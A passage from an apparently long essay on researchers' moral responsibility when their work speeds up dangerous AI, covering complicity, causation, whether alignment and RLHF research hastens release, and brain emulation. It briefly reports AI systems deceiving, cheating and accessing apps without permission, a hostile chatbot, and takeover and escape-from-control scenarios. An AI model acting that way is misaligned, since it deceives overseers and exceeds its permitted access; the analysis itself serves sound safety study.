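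In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), the doctor Chiara Lepora and the philosopher Robert Goodin define complicity as contributing to a wrong that somebody else commits. They hold that the contributor must act voluntarily and know that the act contributes to the wrong, but need not share the wrongdoer's purpose. In their view, how blameworthy the contributor is depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible the contributor is for the act, how much the act contributes, and how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

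Lepora and Goodin measure part of the contribution by its "centrality", which is the share of the possible ways for the wrong to happen that require the act, weighted by probability. Suppose X has an 80% chance of arriving by the route that includes D and a 20% chance of arriving through E. The centrality of D is then 0.8. If there is also an even chance that a cruder method would work in place of D on the first route, D is necessary only 40% of the time, and its centrality is 0.4. They also count how many later choices and chance events come between the act and the wrong, and consider whether anyone can reverse the act. Publishing a method is hard to reverse, while a team that keeps the method inside the company can still decide not to use it.

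A researcher's responsibility also depends on whether they helped plan the work. A scientist who helped plan a nuclear bomb and one who did a technical job to someone else's specification are both complicit, but they played very different roles.

The researcher can be complicit only if somebody else does something wrong. If the company tests its agent thoroughly, has good reason to think it safe, and is unlucky, there may be no wrong for the researcher to be complicit in. The researcher has then helped to cause a disaster, but perhaps nobody deserves much blame for it.

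Complicity may also be justified when it reduces harm. Lepora and Goodin begin with a soldier in a war-torn country who asks, after a medical talk, whether to use condoms when committing rape. The answer is yes, because infection or pregnancy would make a terrible wrong even worse for the victim, although he plainly has a duty not to rape at all. Reliability work can similarly reduce the harm from an agent that nobody should release. But the advice to the soldier presumably doesn't make the rape more likely, whereas the company may be waiting for the agent to become reliable before releasing it. The excuse that "it would happen anyway and I made it less bad" therefore depends on whether the company would have released the agent without the reliability work.

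### Other people's choices and the duty to foresee them

The researcher can also say that somebody else chose to release the agent. In 1959, the legal philosophers Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a later person's free, informed and voluntary act can break the causal chain, reducing everything before it to a background condition. Honoré defended this partly by arguing that if earlier contributors counted equally, the parents, teacher and doctor who made a student's exam success possible would deserve as much credit for it as the student.

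According to the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a later person's choice breaks the legal chain of causation only if they act voluntarily, are not acting on a motive that the earlier person supplied, and are seriously at fault. Serious fault usually means intending the harm, or sometimes recklessly risking it, and negligence is not enough. A terrorist who steals the agent and uses it in an attack would probably break the chain between the researcher and the harm, but a company that releases the agent after careless testing would not. The company's choice is also not clearly independent of the researcher if it had announced that it would release the agent as soon as it had a reliability method.

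Even when the causal chain breaks, the earlier person may be far from innocent. Suppose a man puts a bomb against a prison wall and lights the fuse, knowing the explosion will kill the guard on the other side. The fuse goes out, and a passing stranger relights it for fun. Under the usual legal rules, the man did not cause the guard's death, but hardly anyone would think him blameless.

Critics say Hart and Honoré's criteria are too vague to decide hard cases. When a careless driver injures a pedestrian and the hospital then gives the wrong treatment, the critics would rather ask directly who should bear the risk of bad treatment. In the agent's case that would usually be the company, which can test the agent, limit its access and switch it off. The company therefore has the larger duty, but the researcher may still have a smaller one.

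The philosopher Heather Douglas thinks scientists do have such a duty. She argues in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (2003) that scientists, like everyone else, are responsible for some consequences they don't intend. Someone who knowingly creates an unreasonable risk is reckless, and someone who creates one without noticing, but should have noticed, is negligent. For example, a landowner who burns off brush in a dry summer is negligent if they don't think about how to control the fire, and reckless if they see the danger and go ahead anyway.

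Judging negligence requires deciding how much a person should have foreseen. Douglas thinks this is easier for scientists than for most people, because they work in close communities that regularly discuss what their results might lead to. A reliability researcher whose colleagues talk about unsupervised agents at every conference can't plausibly claim to be surprised when their method is used to build them. A researcher who developed the same method for hospital scheduling would have found that use harder to foresee.

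Some scientists have argued that the search for truth is important enough to excuse them from considering the consequences of their work. Douglas replies that nobody treats truth as the highest value, or parents would hand over their children for toxicity experiments. Scientists also make many choices during a project that outsiders never see. If scientists left this thinking to others, those people would need the power to intervene at every stage, and scientists would lose the independence they were trying to protect.

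Douglas's view doesn't make scientists responsible for every misuse. *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?* (Upworthy Science) says that people who deliberately released a dangerous virus would be the most to blame, but the scientists who had worked out how to make it could share the blame, especially if the misuse was easy to foresee. Official opinion has moved in this direction. *Scientific freedom and social responsibility* (Douglas, 2021) says that recent statements of scientists' responsibilities tie the freedom to do research to social responsibility, whereas people in the second half of the twentieth century mostly saw the two as opposed.

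### Whether everyone is responsible

The main objection to counting work on a dependency path as contributing to the risk is that it seems to make everybody responsible. The agent's builders needed mathematics, electricity and food, so the mathematicians, the power company and the farmers are all involved. Similarly, England would probably not have defeated the Spanish Armada without Scottish timber or the oxygen in the air, but nobody would call these the causes of the victory.

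The objection is right as a criticism of the NESS test used alone, and Chockler and Halpern's measure answers only part of it. If any of a million farms could have fed the engineers, each farmer scores one in a million, which is small enough to ignore. But if only one company could have powered the data centre, it scores 1, the same as the inventor of the reliability method. Treating the power company as less responsible requires a further limit, and people have proposed several.

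Foreseeability limits responsibility, because a person who could not have foreseen a harm is usually not to blame for it. This excuses the mathematician who proved a theorem in 1850 and probably the developer of the hospital scheduling method, but not the power company, whose managers read the same warnings about AI as everyone else. As a danger becomes famous, more people can foresee it even though their work hasn't changed, so this limit alone excuses too few people. A better test is whether the person could have foreseen what their particular piece of work would make possible, as some physicists in 1939 could for their own measurements of fission.

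**Specificity to the harm.** A person wrongly delays a passenger, who then takes a later plane that crashes. The passenger would have lived without the delay, but the delay didn't make a crash more likely. Under the "adequate cause" theory, long orthodox in German civil law, the delay therefore didn't cause the death. Blocking a path would count as a cause if it forced a walker onto a dangerous route beside a canal and the walker fell in. A farmer's work is more like the delay, because it feeds regulators and vaccine developers as well as engineers, and so does little to increase the danger relative to the protection against it. A reliability method for powerful agents is more like the blocked path if the agents' release depended on it.

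Another difference is that the builders can take food and electricity for granted, because these are normally available, but not a missing method. What is normal or typical affects what people call a cause, and Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a refined definition of causation that takes this into account.

Specificity is the best answer to the farmer objection. The judge should measure it by how much the result adds to the danger compared with how much it adds to protection against it, given what the builders already have. Counting the result's uses is not enough, because the hospital scheduling method may have a hundred harmless applications and still be the one thing the agent lacked.

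Causal responsibility seems to fade over a long series of events. Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon may have been necessary for somebody to be reading an encyclopedia article today, but so many other events have contributed since that he hardly seems responsible. Physical distance and time are poor guides to how much responsibility fades. In a real case, a woman in California poisoned someone on the other side of the United States by sending her candy. The number of steps is a slightly better guide. In the running example, the data centre is the first step and the final assembly is the last, yet taking a year off either brings X forward by a year.

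How close the research is to the catastrophe probably matters mostly because each later step could fail or someone could refuse to take it. If three later decisions each have an even chance of stopping the agent's release, the research leads to release only one time in eight. Someone who has already counted those chances when estimating the added risk shouldn't also reduce the researcher's responsibility because the work is remote.

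**Intention.** In *Complicity*, Kutz (2000) describes a bank robbery in which a guard is killed. The getaway driver knew there would be a robbery, but not that the target was a bank. The dealer who sold the shotgun failed to check the buyer's police record. Most people would blame the driver more than the dealer, even if the robbery needed the gun as much as the car. Intention can therefore increase blame, but blame shouldn't require it, because almost nobody who works on powerful AI intends a catastrophe. Requiring intention would clear the reliability researcher, but it would also clear the executive who released the agent despite clear warnings.

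**Share of the advance.** It seems fair to blame people in proportion to how far their work brought the technology forward. This excludes farmers and teachers, since the engineers would have eaten and learned mathematics anyway. But advances don't simply add up. In the earlier example, a faster data centre and a faster reliability method together brought X forward by five years, but each one's credit depended on which the judge counted first. The Shapley value can divide those five years by averaging each one's credit over the two orders, which gives the data centre four years and the method one.

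A researcher deciding what to do should compare X's date with and without a faster method, rather than use this average. If the researcher knows that the data centre is on schedule for year 6, the two dates will be the same. The average is more useful afterwards, when several people have acted and a judge wants to divide the blame without favouring whoever comes first in the calculation. Even then, it divides only the amount by which X arrived earlier, and if the earlier date did not make a catastrophe more likely, there is no extra risk to blame anyone for.

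These limits serve different purposes, so a judge shouldn't pick just one. If a person could not have foreseen the use, or the work favoured the danger no more than protection, they are not to blame. Otherwise, blame increases with the size of the advance and the resulting risk, and intention or a role in planning increases it further. The power company is not to blame as long as it is running an ordinary service, because electricity is not specific to the agent. If it built a dedicated plant to let the agent's developer escape a regulator's limit on computing power, its position would be much closer to the reliability researcher's.

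### If every replaceable person is excused

Limiting blame to the difference a person makes creates the opposite problem. Kutz points out that the most important harms of modern life result from collective action, and that one individual rarely makes a difference to them. If people answer only for the effects they produce themselves, hardly anyone is accountable for these harms.

Suppose ten teams all finish the reliability method in year 7. If any one of them had refused to work on it, X would still have arrived in year 12, so each team can truthfully say that it made no difference. But if all ten had refused and nobody else had stepped in, the builders would have had to wait until year 15 for E. Together, the teams brought X forward by three years. The executive who releases the agent can make the same excuse by pointing to a rival company that would have released one in the autumn. If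 all these excuses are valid, nobody is responsible for a catastrophe that a few dozen people knowingly made possible.

The law doesn't accept this excuse when two people culpably start fires that merge and burn down a house. Each is liable, even though the other fire would have burned it anyway. In the case of the ten teams, Parfit's group includes all ten, and Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility gives each team 1/10. An equal share of the three years is about three and a half months per team, which is far from negligible.

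The case is different if one team did the work and nine others were only willing to. The nine are not part of the cause and cannot share the blame for work they never did. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, the team that acted can score 1, because the judge may hold fixed that the others did nothing. Lepora and Goodin discuss an assassin with a backup who will shoot if the first gun jams. The victim would probably have died anyway, but the first assassin is still a murderer.

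Reliability research differs from assassination in a way that favours the researcher. An assassination is wrong whether or not a backup assassin is waiting, whereas much of the case against the research is that it makes the release come sooner. If a rival would have published the same method a month later, the researcher has caused at most a month's extra danger. That is a good reason to think the choice did little harm, but a weaker reason to think it was right, especially if the researcher was knowingly helping the company to release the agent recklessly.

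The excuse that someone else would do the work anyway also needs evidence. The structural biologists greatly overestimated their chance of being scooped even though they had no need to excuse their work, and a researcher who wants to believe the work is harmless has an additional reason to overestimate the competition. When ten teams really are replaceable, each should consider whether the other nine would agree to stop, because the three years depend on what all ten do.

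## AI alignment research that makes systems easier to release

Alignment means getting an AI system to do what a person or institution wants. Critics of alignment research argue that companies won't release a system until it behaves well enough, so research that improves its behavior leads to earlier release. But some dangers, they argue, remain however well the system behaves, such as a user who wants to build a biological weapon. They conclude that earlier release brings those dangers sooner and leaves people less time to prepare for them.

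The argument that this research increases risk fails if companies would release badly behaved systems anyway, or if somebody else would have done the research just as soon. It also fails if better alignment removes more danger than earlier release adds.

### Robustness and the day of release

Andrew Critch gave an early version of the argument in 2020, in a survey of ten areas of AI research. Critch scored each area out of 10 for how much it helps prevent AI from causing human extinction or something equally bad, and called the scores entirely subjective. Interpretability got 8, as did research on holding AI systems and their makers to account. Fairness got 6. The lowest scores, 1 each, went to preference learning, which teaches AI systems what people want, and robustness to conditions that differ from those in training.

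Critch gave these two fields low scores partly because companies need robust products that suit their customers, and will pay for the research anyway. Critch also thought progress in alignment would bring powerful systems into use sooner, leaving less time to agree on treaties about them. When a commenter questioned this, Critch replied that reliability matters so much to release decisions that treating it as the only factor is roughly right. On this view, a company releases its system once reliability reaches a fixed level. Robustness research doesn't change that level, so it "mostly just moves deployment-day a bit earlier in time".

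The commenter found it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together and release a system when the total is high enough. The two rules can give very different results. Suppose an agent's power starts at 40 points and rises by 10 a year, while its reliability starts at 20 and rises by 5. A new method adds 15 points of reliability at the start.

| Company releases the agent when | Without the method | With the method |
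|---|---|---|
| Reliability reaches 40 | Year 4: power 80, reliability 40 | Year 1: power 50, reliability 40 |
| Power plus reliability reaches 120 | Year 4: power 80, reliability 40 | Year 3: power 70, reliability 50 |

Under Critch's rule, the method brings the release forward by three years, and the agent is no more reliable at release than it would have been without the method. Under the commenter's rule, the release moves by only one year, and the agent is more reliable and less powerful.

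Critch's rule is less alarming than the three years make it seem, because the agent released in year 1 is also much weaker. Suppose that only an agent with at least 70 points of power could cause a catastrophe, and that the company keeps upgrading its agent after release. Under either rule, the first dangerous agent then comes into use in year 3 instead of year 4, with a reliability of 50 instead of 40. This assumes that power rises at the same rate either way. If the company spends revenue from the early release on training, power rises faster and the first dangerous agent comes into use even earlier.

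Critch recommended learning about robustness research and didn't want people to avoid it for fear of bringing release forward. Suppose people will run some AI process a million times, and a single failure could be catastrophic. To be even 55% sure that every run will be safe, they need to be about 99.99994% sure of each one. Robustness researchers study the closely related problem of how to tell whether a process that was safe the first thousand times will stay safe as conditions change.

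Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disagreed with the ranking. Shah put the risk of an existentially bad alignment failure at 10% even without special efforts by people concerned about the long-term future, mainly because companies have strong incentives to prevent one. Shah and Critch may have agreed about the incentives, but Shah was much more optimistic that ordinary governance would deal with the remaining dangers, and so saw less reason to rank governance so far above alignment.

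Shah also argued that the low-scoring fields would help with governance. Critch wanted researchers to show that developers could meet the demands that governments and the public are likely to make of AI. Shah expected most of these demands to be loosely worded, for example that a system be fair or not pass itself off as human. To meet such a demand, developers have to train the system to behave that way and make sure it still does in new situations, which takes both something close to preference learning and robustness research. If Shah is right, these fields are on the path to effective regulation as well as to release, and a judge has to estimate how much they advance each.

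### Nielsen's market-supplied safety

Nielsen describes alignment as "market-supplied safety". Customers, governments and the press all want AI systems that behave acceptably, so companies pay for alignment research. Nobody has a similar commercial reason to stop dangerous technologies from becoming cheap and easy to make, and Nielsen thinks work to prevent this is critically undersupplied.

Nielsen also doubts that alignment can last. A developer who wants an unrestricted system can leave out the guardrails. Armies, for example, are unlikely to accept a system that withholds dangerous knowledge. Guardrails are also cheap to remove. The biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues spent only a few hundred dollars retraining a freely available model to be far more helpful to somebody trying to obtain a pandemic virus.

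AI researcher David Krueger makes a related point with a thought experiment in his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety* (Krueger, 2023). If everybody woke up tomorrow a thousand times smarter, existing laws and norms probably wouldn't be enough, because many people would exploit weaknesses that nobody can exploit now. If only the head of one AI company woke up a million times smarter, power would become extremely concentrated. Systems aligned with their users resemble the first case, and systems aligned with their developers resemble the second.

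In a June 2025 postscript, Nielsen replied to people who thought he opposed aligning AI at all. He compared alignment to a swimmer's arm strength. Olympic swimmers need strong arms, but a swimmer who trains only for strength will eventually get slower. He thinks alignment is likewise useful for making superintelligence safe, but that people have confused it with the whole goal.

The postscript also suggests that researchers ask whether their work makes AI companies "more central and powerful" or builds capacity elsewhere in society, especially in governance and defence. Nielsen thinks an additional person should nearly always choose the second kind of work and almost never choose market-supplied safety. He says that many of the people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have probably made extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong.

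These two claims are in some tension. If the market will always supply enough alignment research, then a researcher who joins the field is easy to replace, and so does little good but also little to bring superintelligence forward. For alignment researchers to have noticeably raised the risk of extinction, at least some of them must have been hard to replace. Both claims could be true if a few pioneers brought superintelligence forward before companies were interested in alignment, and their successors fill posts that somebody else would have taken. In that case Nielsen has a good argument against joining a company's alignment team today, but the argument is mostly that the work would do little good, and only slightly that it would add to the danger.

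The litmus test has another weakness, which Nielsen partly admits. People who work on governance and defence increasingly need AI to do it, so their work probably strengthens the companies too. The test also measures who gains power, not how likely a catastrophe is. A method that stopped agents from seizing control of their own servers might strengthen a company and still lower the risk.

Several people replied that Nielsen underrates control. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and a colleague of Nielsen's, says that if one superintelligence comes to dominate the world, alignment is the goal after all. Nielsen answers that alignment is still only part of the goal and is likely to be well supplied. He also thinks that alignment work has probably hastened a single dominant superintelligence while making it less likely overall, and calls the issue "genuinely very complicated".

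Other readers pointed out that an AI system might take over without inventing a new weapon, because people had put it in charge of robots and infrastructure. Some argued that an aligned superintelligence could foresee dangerous technologies and refuse to develop them, just as physicists foresaw a nuclear chain reaction before anyone had discovered fission. They thought better institutions would only buy time, while an aligned superintelligence could offer a permanent solution. One objection was that such a system would have to either override governments or obey one of them, and that both would be dangerous.

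The verdict on alignment research depends more on this disagreement than on the exact release date. Alignment removes most of the danger if it comes mainly from systems that escape control, so a somewhat earlier release may be acceptable. If the danger comes mainly from people using obedient systems, alignment removes little of it, and almost any earlier release is a reason against the research.

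### When partial alignment is worse than none

Krueger's talk also describes a "ditch of danger". A company has no incentive to release a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful for many things but is still not trustworthy, and the company has a huge incentive to release it. Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people, so the company has too little reason to wait. Krueger imagines a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 deaths on average.

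Some invented numbers show the shape of the ditch:

| Alignment | Chance of release | Chance of catastrophe if released | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 5% | 20% | 1.0% |
| Partial | 90% | 8% | 7.2% |
| Good | 95% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Research that takes the system from poor to partial alignment raises the risk sevenfold, even though each released system is safer than before. Research that takes it from partial to good alignment lowers the risk below its starting level. The same project could do either, depending on how far alignment has already progressed. This assumes that the threshold for passing a company's internal review is lower than the threshold for avoiding disaster, which one commenter on Critch's survey said is probably the case. If a regulator raised the first threshold to match the second, companies would not release partially aligned systems, and most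 of the increase in risk would disappear.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety*, go further and argue that safety measures can be harmful even if they work. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet off the ground. The chalk would help her climb higher, and a fall from higher up could kill her, so it would be wrong to give it to her. They find the same pattern in AI and make four assumptions:

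- A safety failure is certain to happen at some point. They count any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful the AI is when it first fails, the worse people should expect things to be.
- Safety measures postpone the first failure, so the AI will be more powerful when it comes.
- People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't take the safety measures. Safety might improve faster than danger and prevent the failure altogether, but Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safeguard relies on fallible people, rules or devices. They add that near-perfect safety requires ever finer control, while destruction requires hardly any. Even if safety and danger stayed evenly matched on average, they argue, a brief lapse would eventually occur, and it would be worse if it happened later.

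They also discuss a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Somebody who can save only the village should obviously do so, even though the first successful attack will then be the larger one on the town. This shows that we should not always minimise the size of the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues reply that with AI, nobody can be sure that the later disasters will happen regardless, and a small early disaster might lead people to take precautions against a larger one.

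In a forum discussion of *AI Safety*, one reader objected that the climber doesn't have to keep climbing. Many people who worry about AI want to pause its development, and a pause is also a safety measure. The argument depends heavily on whether development ever stops or becomes safe. Suppose the chance of a first failure is 10% a year, a safety measure cuts it to 5%, and a failure in year 1 does one unit of damage, a failure in year 2 does two, and so on.

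| Yearly chance of failure | Expected damage if development never stops | Expected damage if the danger ends after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 6.4 |
| 5% | 20 | 5.7 |

If development continues forever, a failure is certain and the safety measure doubles the expected damage, as Cappelen and colleagues say. If the danger ends after 20 years, the measure raises the chance of avoiding any failure from 12% to 36% and lowers the expected damage. The argument is therefore strongest against safety measures that let people keep building more powerful systems indefinitely, and much weaker against those that help the world get through a dangerous period.

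The philosopher Inchul Yum argued in 2024 that alignment makes the world less safe because it makes AI systems easier for malicious people to use. Kirk-Giannini replies in *Is Alignment Unsafe?* that alignment should be compared with a world in which AI research continues at its normal rate without it. Many of the harms Yum lists, such as surveillance, would probably happen in that world too, so they don't count against alignment. Yum's list also leaves out catastrophes caused by misaligned systems, which alignment is meant to prevent. Kirk-Giannini accepts that there may be a difficult trade-off between misalignment and misuse. But to show that alignment does harm on balance, a critic would have to show that it increases expected harm from misuse more than it reduces expected harm from misalignment.

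### Human feedback as a test case

The best-documented case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. Paul Christiano led early work on it at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, as a step towards aligning more powerful systems. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT. Earlier chatbots had often been offensive, and Nielsen thinks RLHF played a crucial role in ChatGPT's success, which helped start a race to build superintelligence.

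In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defends the work because he thinks researchers need to solve basic problems before they can make progress on harder ones, and because many of the more ambitious alignment methods use the same components as RLHF. He also doubts that RLHF did much to speed up AI. He argues that developers could have got nearly the same results by training models to imitate good answers, and that others would certainly have developed RLHF as it became more valuable.

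Christiano also thinks that holding back useful methods would have created an overhang, with people underestimating AI for longer and progress becoming more abrupt once they noticed. He would prefer the first transformative AI to cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, because that would leave less room for a sudden increase in spending. He expects most effective safety work to happen once researchers can study systems close to being dangerous.

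In a footnote added later, Christiano guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years. Three tenths of a percent of four years is about four days, which matches his other guess that the work brought powerful AI forward by "a few days". He thinks even a week would not have done major harm, since few people were working to reduce the risk in 2018. In Gan's scenario, by contrast, the early months are the most valuable. The two differ because Gan assumes safety researchers are already making good use of the time.

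Oliver Habryka disputed this in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which OpenAI had released much earlier with far less public attention. He estimated that ChatGPT's success was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a good deal, and that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and people hadn't realised how good language models already were.

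Some of the disagreement between Habryka and Christiano disappeared when they compared definitions. Habryka was counting total investment in AI of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of only 2% to 5%. Christiano readily accepted that, and estimated that cancelling the ChatGPT release would have delayed powerful AI by 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the extra money went more directly into building AGI and there was some chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, or at least 4 to 8 weeks.

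These figures are closer than they look, since Christiano's few days are for his own contribution and the weeks are for a whole product. Neither man thought RLHF had moved the date by years. Habryka was more worried that Google and Microsoft had joined the race and would be harder to regulate than smaller companies, which would raise the risk even if the date had not moved. Another commenter thought regulation might become easier, because large companies often support rules they can afford and smaller competitors cannot, and because the sudden attention might make the public want regulation.

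They also disagreed about whether the research was replaceable. Christiano was sure that John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good in any case. Habryka replied that Schulman was motivated by safety and might have avoided the work if someone had convinced him of its commercial effects. As further evidence, Habryka noted that Anthropic was the only other laboratory with its own version when ChatGPT came out, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

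Weeks later, in early 2023, Microsoft released Sydney, a chatbot for its search engine Bing that was often aggressive towards users. An outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it with the next best method instead of RLHF. Habryka thought Sydney was commercially unviable and concluded that the difference between the methods mattered a lot. This is evidence against Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF, but it depends on the guess about Sydney's training.

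RLHF soon became standard, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all used it in their leading models in 2023. The industry therefore probably would not have gone without it for long. But everyone had seen ChatGPT succeed by then, so this adoption doesn't show how soon others would have developed RLHF without that example. Christiano also hoped that RLHF would lead to better methods, which has taken longer than he expected. He had thought that some of the more ambitious methods would start to give interesting results in fairly small models, and later said he was wrong by a factor of about 100 in model size.

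### Whether the work leaves capabilities alone

Defenders of alignment research often assume that it does not affect capabilities. Christiano makes the more careful claim that RLHF doesn't seem to increase the capabilities most relevant to risk, and speeds up AI only indirectly, by making it more useful. This is hard to test, partly because many measures of safety also measure capabilities.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues measured how closely language models' scores on many safety tests follow their general capability. They combined dozens of models' scores on standard capability tests into one overall score per model, which captured roughly three quarters of the variation. Some tests of truthfulness and ethical knowledge had correlations of around 0.8 with this overall score, so a more capable model nearly always looked safer on them. The relationship was weaker for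 other tests, including some measures of bias and of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models did worse because they knew more.

The study supports the warning that a company could present ordinary progress in capabilities as progress in safety. It doesn't show that safety research increases capabilities, because the correlation could arise entirely from capabilities raising the safety scores. If so, the scores would have risen anyway. A researcher who works on raising them is then easy to replace and has little effect on safety, and probably little on the release date.

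Reliability does not seem to improve automatically with general progress in AI. The agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested became much more accurate between 2024 and 2026 but only slightly more reliable. Market demand has not produced large gains in reliability either, so a researcher who finds a way to improve it may make a real difference. But the same result strengthens the case that poor reliability is delaying release, and that this research would bring release forward.

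### Release decisions in 2026

When Critch and Nielsen wrote, there was little public evidence that alignment was holding up the release of a powerful model. The clearest example so far is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra because of poor results on alignment tests. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at doing tasks without human help. OpenAI wasn't generally slow to release models, since it had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more models the week before. The case is very close to the situation the argument describes.

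The delay seems to have been short. If GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, replaced the model planned for October, OpenAI lost roughly two to six weeks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said more generally that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. This evidence supports the first step of the argument, at least for one company. It also suggests that OpenAI quickly assigns people to alignment problems that hold up a valuable product, so a single outside researcher may save it only weeks.

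The condition applies only to faults that the company can see. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough to hold back a system until it is solved, and illegible if they would release the system anyway because the problem is obscure or hard to grasp. Dai argues that solving a legible problem brings release forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones. Work on parallel problems uses up serial time in a similar way in Soares's model. Dai concludes that working on highly legible problems has low or even negative value, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

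On this view, fixing GPT-6.1 Astra's deception would be of doubtful benefit, since OpenAI had noticed it and would not release the model until it was fixed. Discovering a kind of deception that the company's tests miss would be much more valuable, and might even delay a release. But once the company knew about the problem, working on a solution would start to bring release forward, so a researcher might have to keep switching to new problems.

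Dai considers a reply, based on Christiano's defence of RLHF, that some obscure problems can't be solved until people have solved more obvious ones, so aligning today's models may be a prerequisite for aligning much more powerful ones. Dai accepts that this is possible but would ask whether there are even more obscure problems that are safer to work on. Another commenter thinks Dai's argument is too favourable to obvious fixes, because RLHF and similar methods often make the hidden problems worse.

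The most serious objection is that leaders may not wait even for problems they can see. One commenter noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". If such problems don't stop a release, solving them doesn't bring it forward and only makes the released system safer. One company did wait in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, though a large customer didn't wait with Grok. Whether alignment work speeds up a release therefore depends on the company and the fault.

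According to The Next Web, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested on November 30, 2026 that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a company could pass each one only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. Safety research would then be a prerequisite for more powerful AI, along with chips and data. This would deliberately put anyone who completed the last missing safeguard on the critical path, and they could no longer say that their work had nothing to do with capabilities.

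Defenders can still call this arrangement safer. Suppose companies could build the next level of AI in year 3, but adequate safeguards would take until year 5, or year 4 with a particular researcher's help.

| Arrangement | Next level arrives | Safeguards ready when it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | Year 3 | No |
| Limit, without the researcher | Year 5 | Yes |
| Limit, with the researcher | Year 4 | Yes |

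The researcher brings the next level forward by a year compared with the limit alone. But the AI still arrives a year later than it would have without the limit, and with safeguards it would otherwise have lacked. Companies are also more likely to accept and keep a limit they expect to be able to meet. Anthropic gave up its earlier commitment to pause, and companies might also abandon a limit that nobody could ever satisfy. If the limit stays in force only because of safety research, then without the researcher the next level might arrive in year 3 instead of year 5.

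Much depends on how the companies would define the limits and the safeguards. OpenAI suggested setting the limits by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could make models more capable without improving their predictions of text. A company's models could then become more dangerous without reaching a limit, so their development would not have to wait for research on safeguards. Similarly, if "adequate" safeguards have to address only faults that company leaders already recognise, each new safeguard could let the companies pass another limit while the problems Dai worries about remain unsolved.

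## Brain emulation and the danger of stopping halfway

Whole brain emulation means copying a particular person's brain into a computer program that thinks and behaves as that person would. Some people who worry about AI want emulation to come first, because a copied person would start out with human values, which nobody knows how to build into an AI from scratch. But emulation researchers learn how brains work, and AI developers may be able to use that knowledge long before anyone can copy a person. Emulation research might therefore lead to a different technology from the one it aims at, unlike alignment research, which makes a system fit to release.

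### What an emulation needs

*Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (Bostrom, 2014) describes the usual plan for emulating a brain. Technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices and photograph the slices through an array of microscopes. Software would map the connections between neurons from the images. Engineers would then combine this map with models of how each type of neuron behaves and run the result on a very powerful computer.

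Emulating a particular person's brain therefore requires a scan of that brain, models of what its cells do, and enough computing power to run the emulation. Sandberg, who built a statistical model of when emulation might arrive, also requires a project that can afford the computing power. The task is daunting because a human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion connections between them.

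### Technology coupling

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls two technologies coupled if developing one tends to lead to the other, either because the other has to come first or because it is an obvious next step. Coupling complicates differential technological development, because speeding up a good technology is pointless if a terrible one has to be developed first or follows immediately.

Bostrom's main example is neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying any brain accurately. He thinks emulation research would probably produce it before a full emulation. This is debatable, because engineers could in principle copy a brain without understanding how it thinks. In practice, though, they would collect a lot of data and build working models of brain circuits along the way, which might be enough for neuromorphic AI. Bostrom considers it especially unsafe because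 its developers could succeed without fully understanding what they had built, and it would not inherit human motives.

A push for emulation could therefore backfire, as some invented numbers show:

| What arrives first | Chance without a push | Chance with a push | Chance of catastrophe if it arrives first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| AI built from scratch | 85% | 65% | 20% |
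| Neuromorphic AI | 10% | 25% | 30% |

The push doubles the chance that emulation, the safest technology, arrives first, but the total risk rises from 20.5% to 21.5% because the chance that neuromorphic AI arrives first increases even more. On these numbers, a push reduces the total risk only if it adds more to emulation's chance of arriving first than to neuromorphic AI's.

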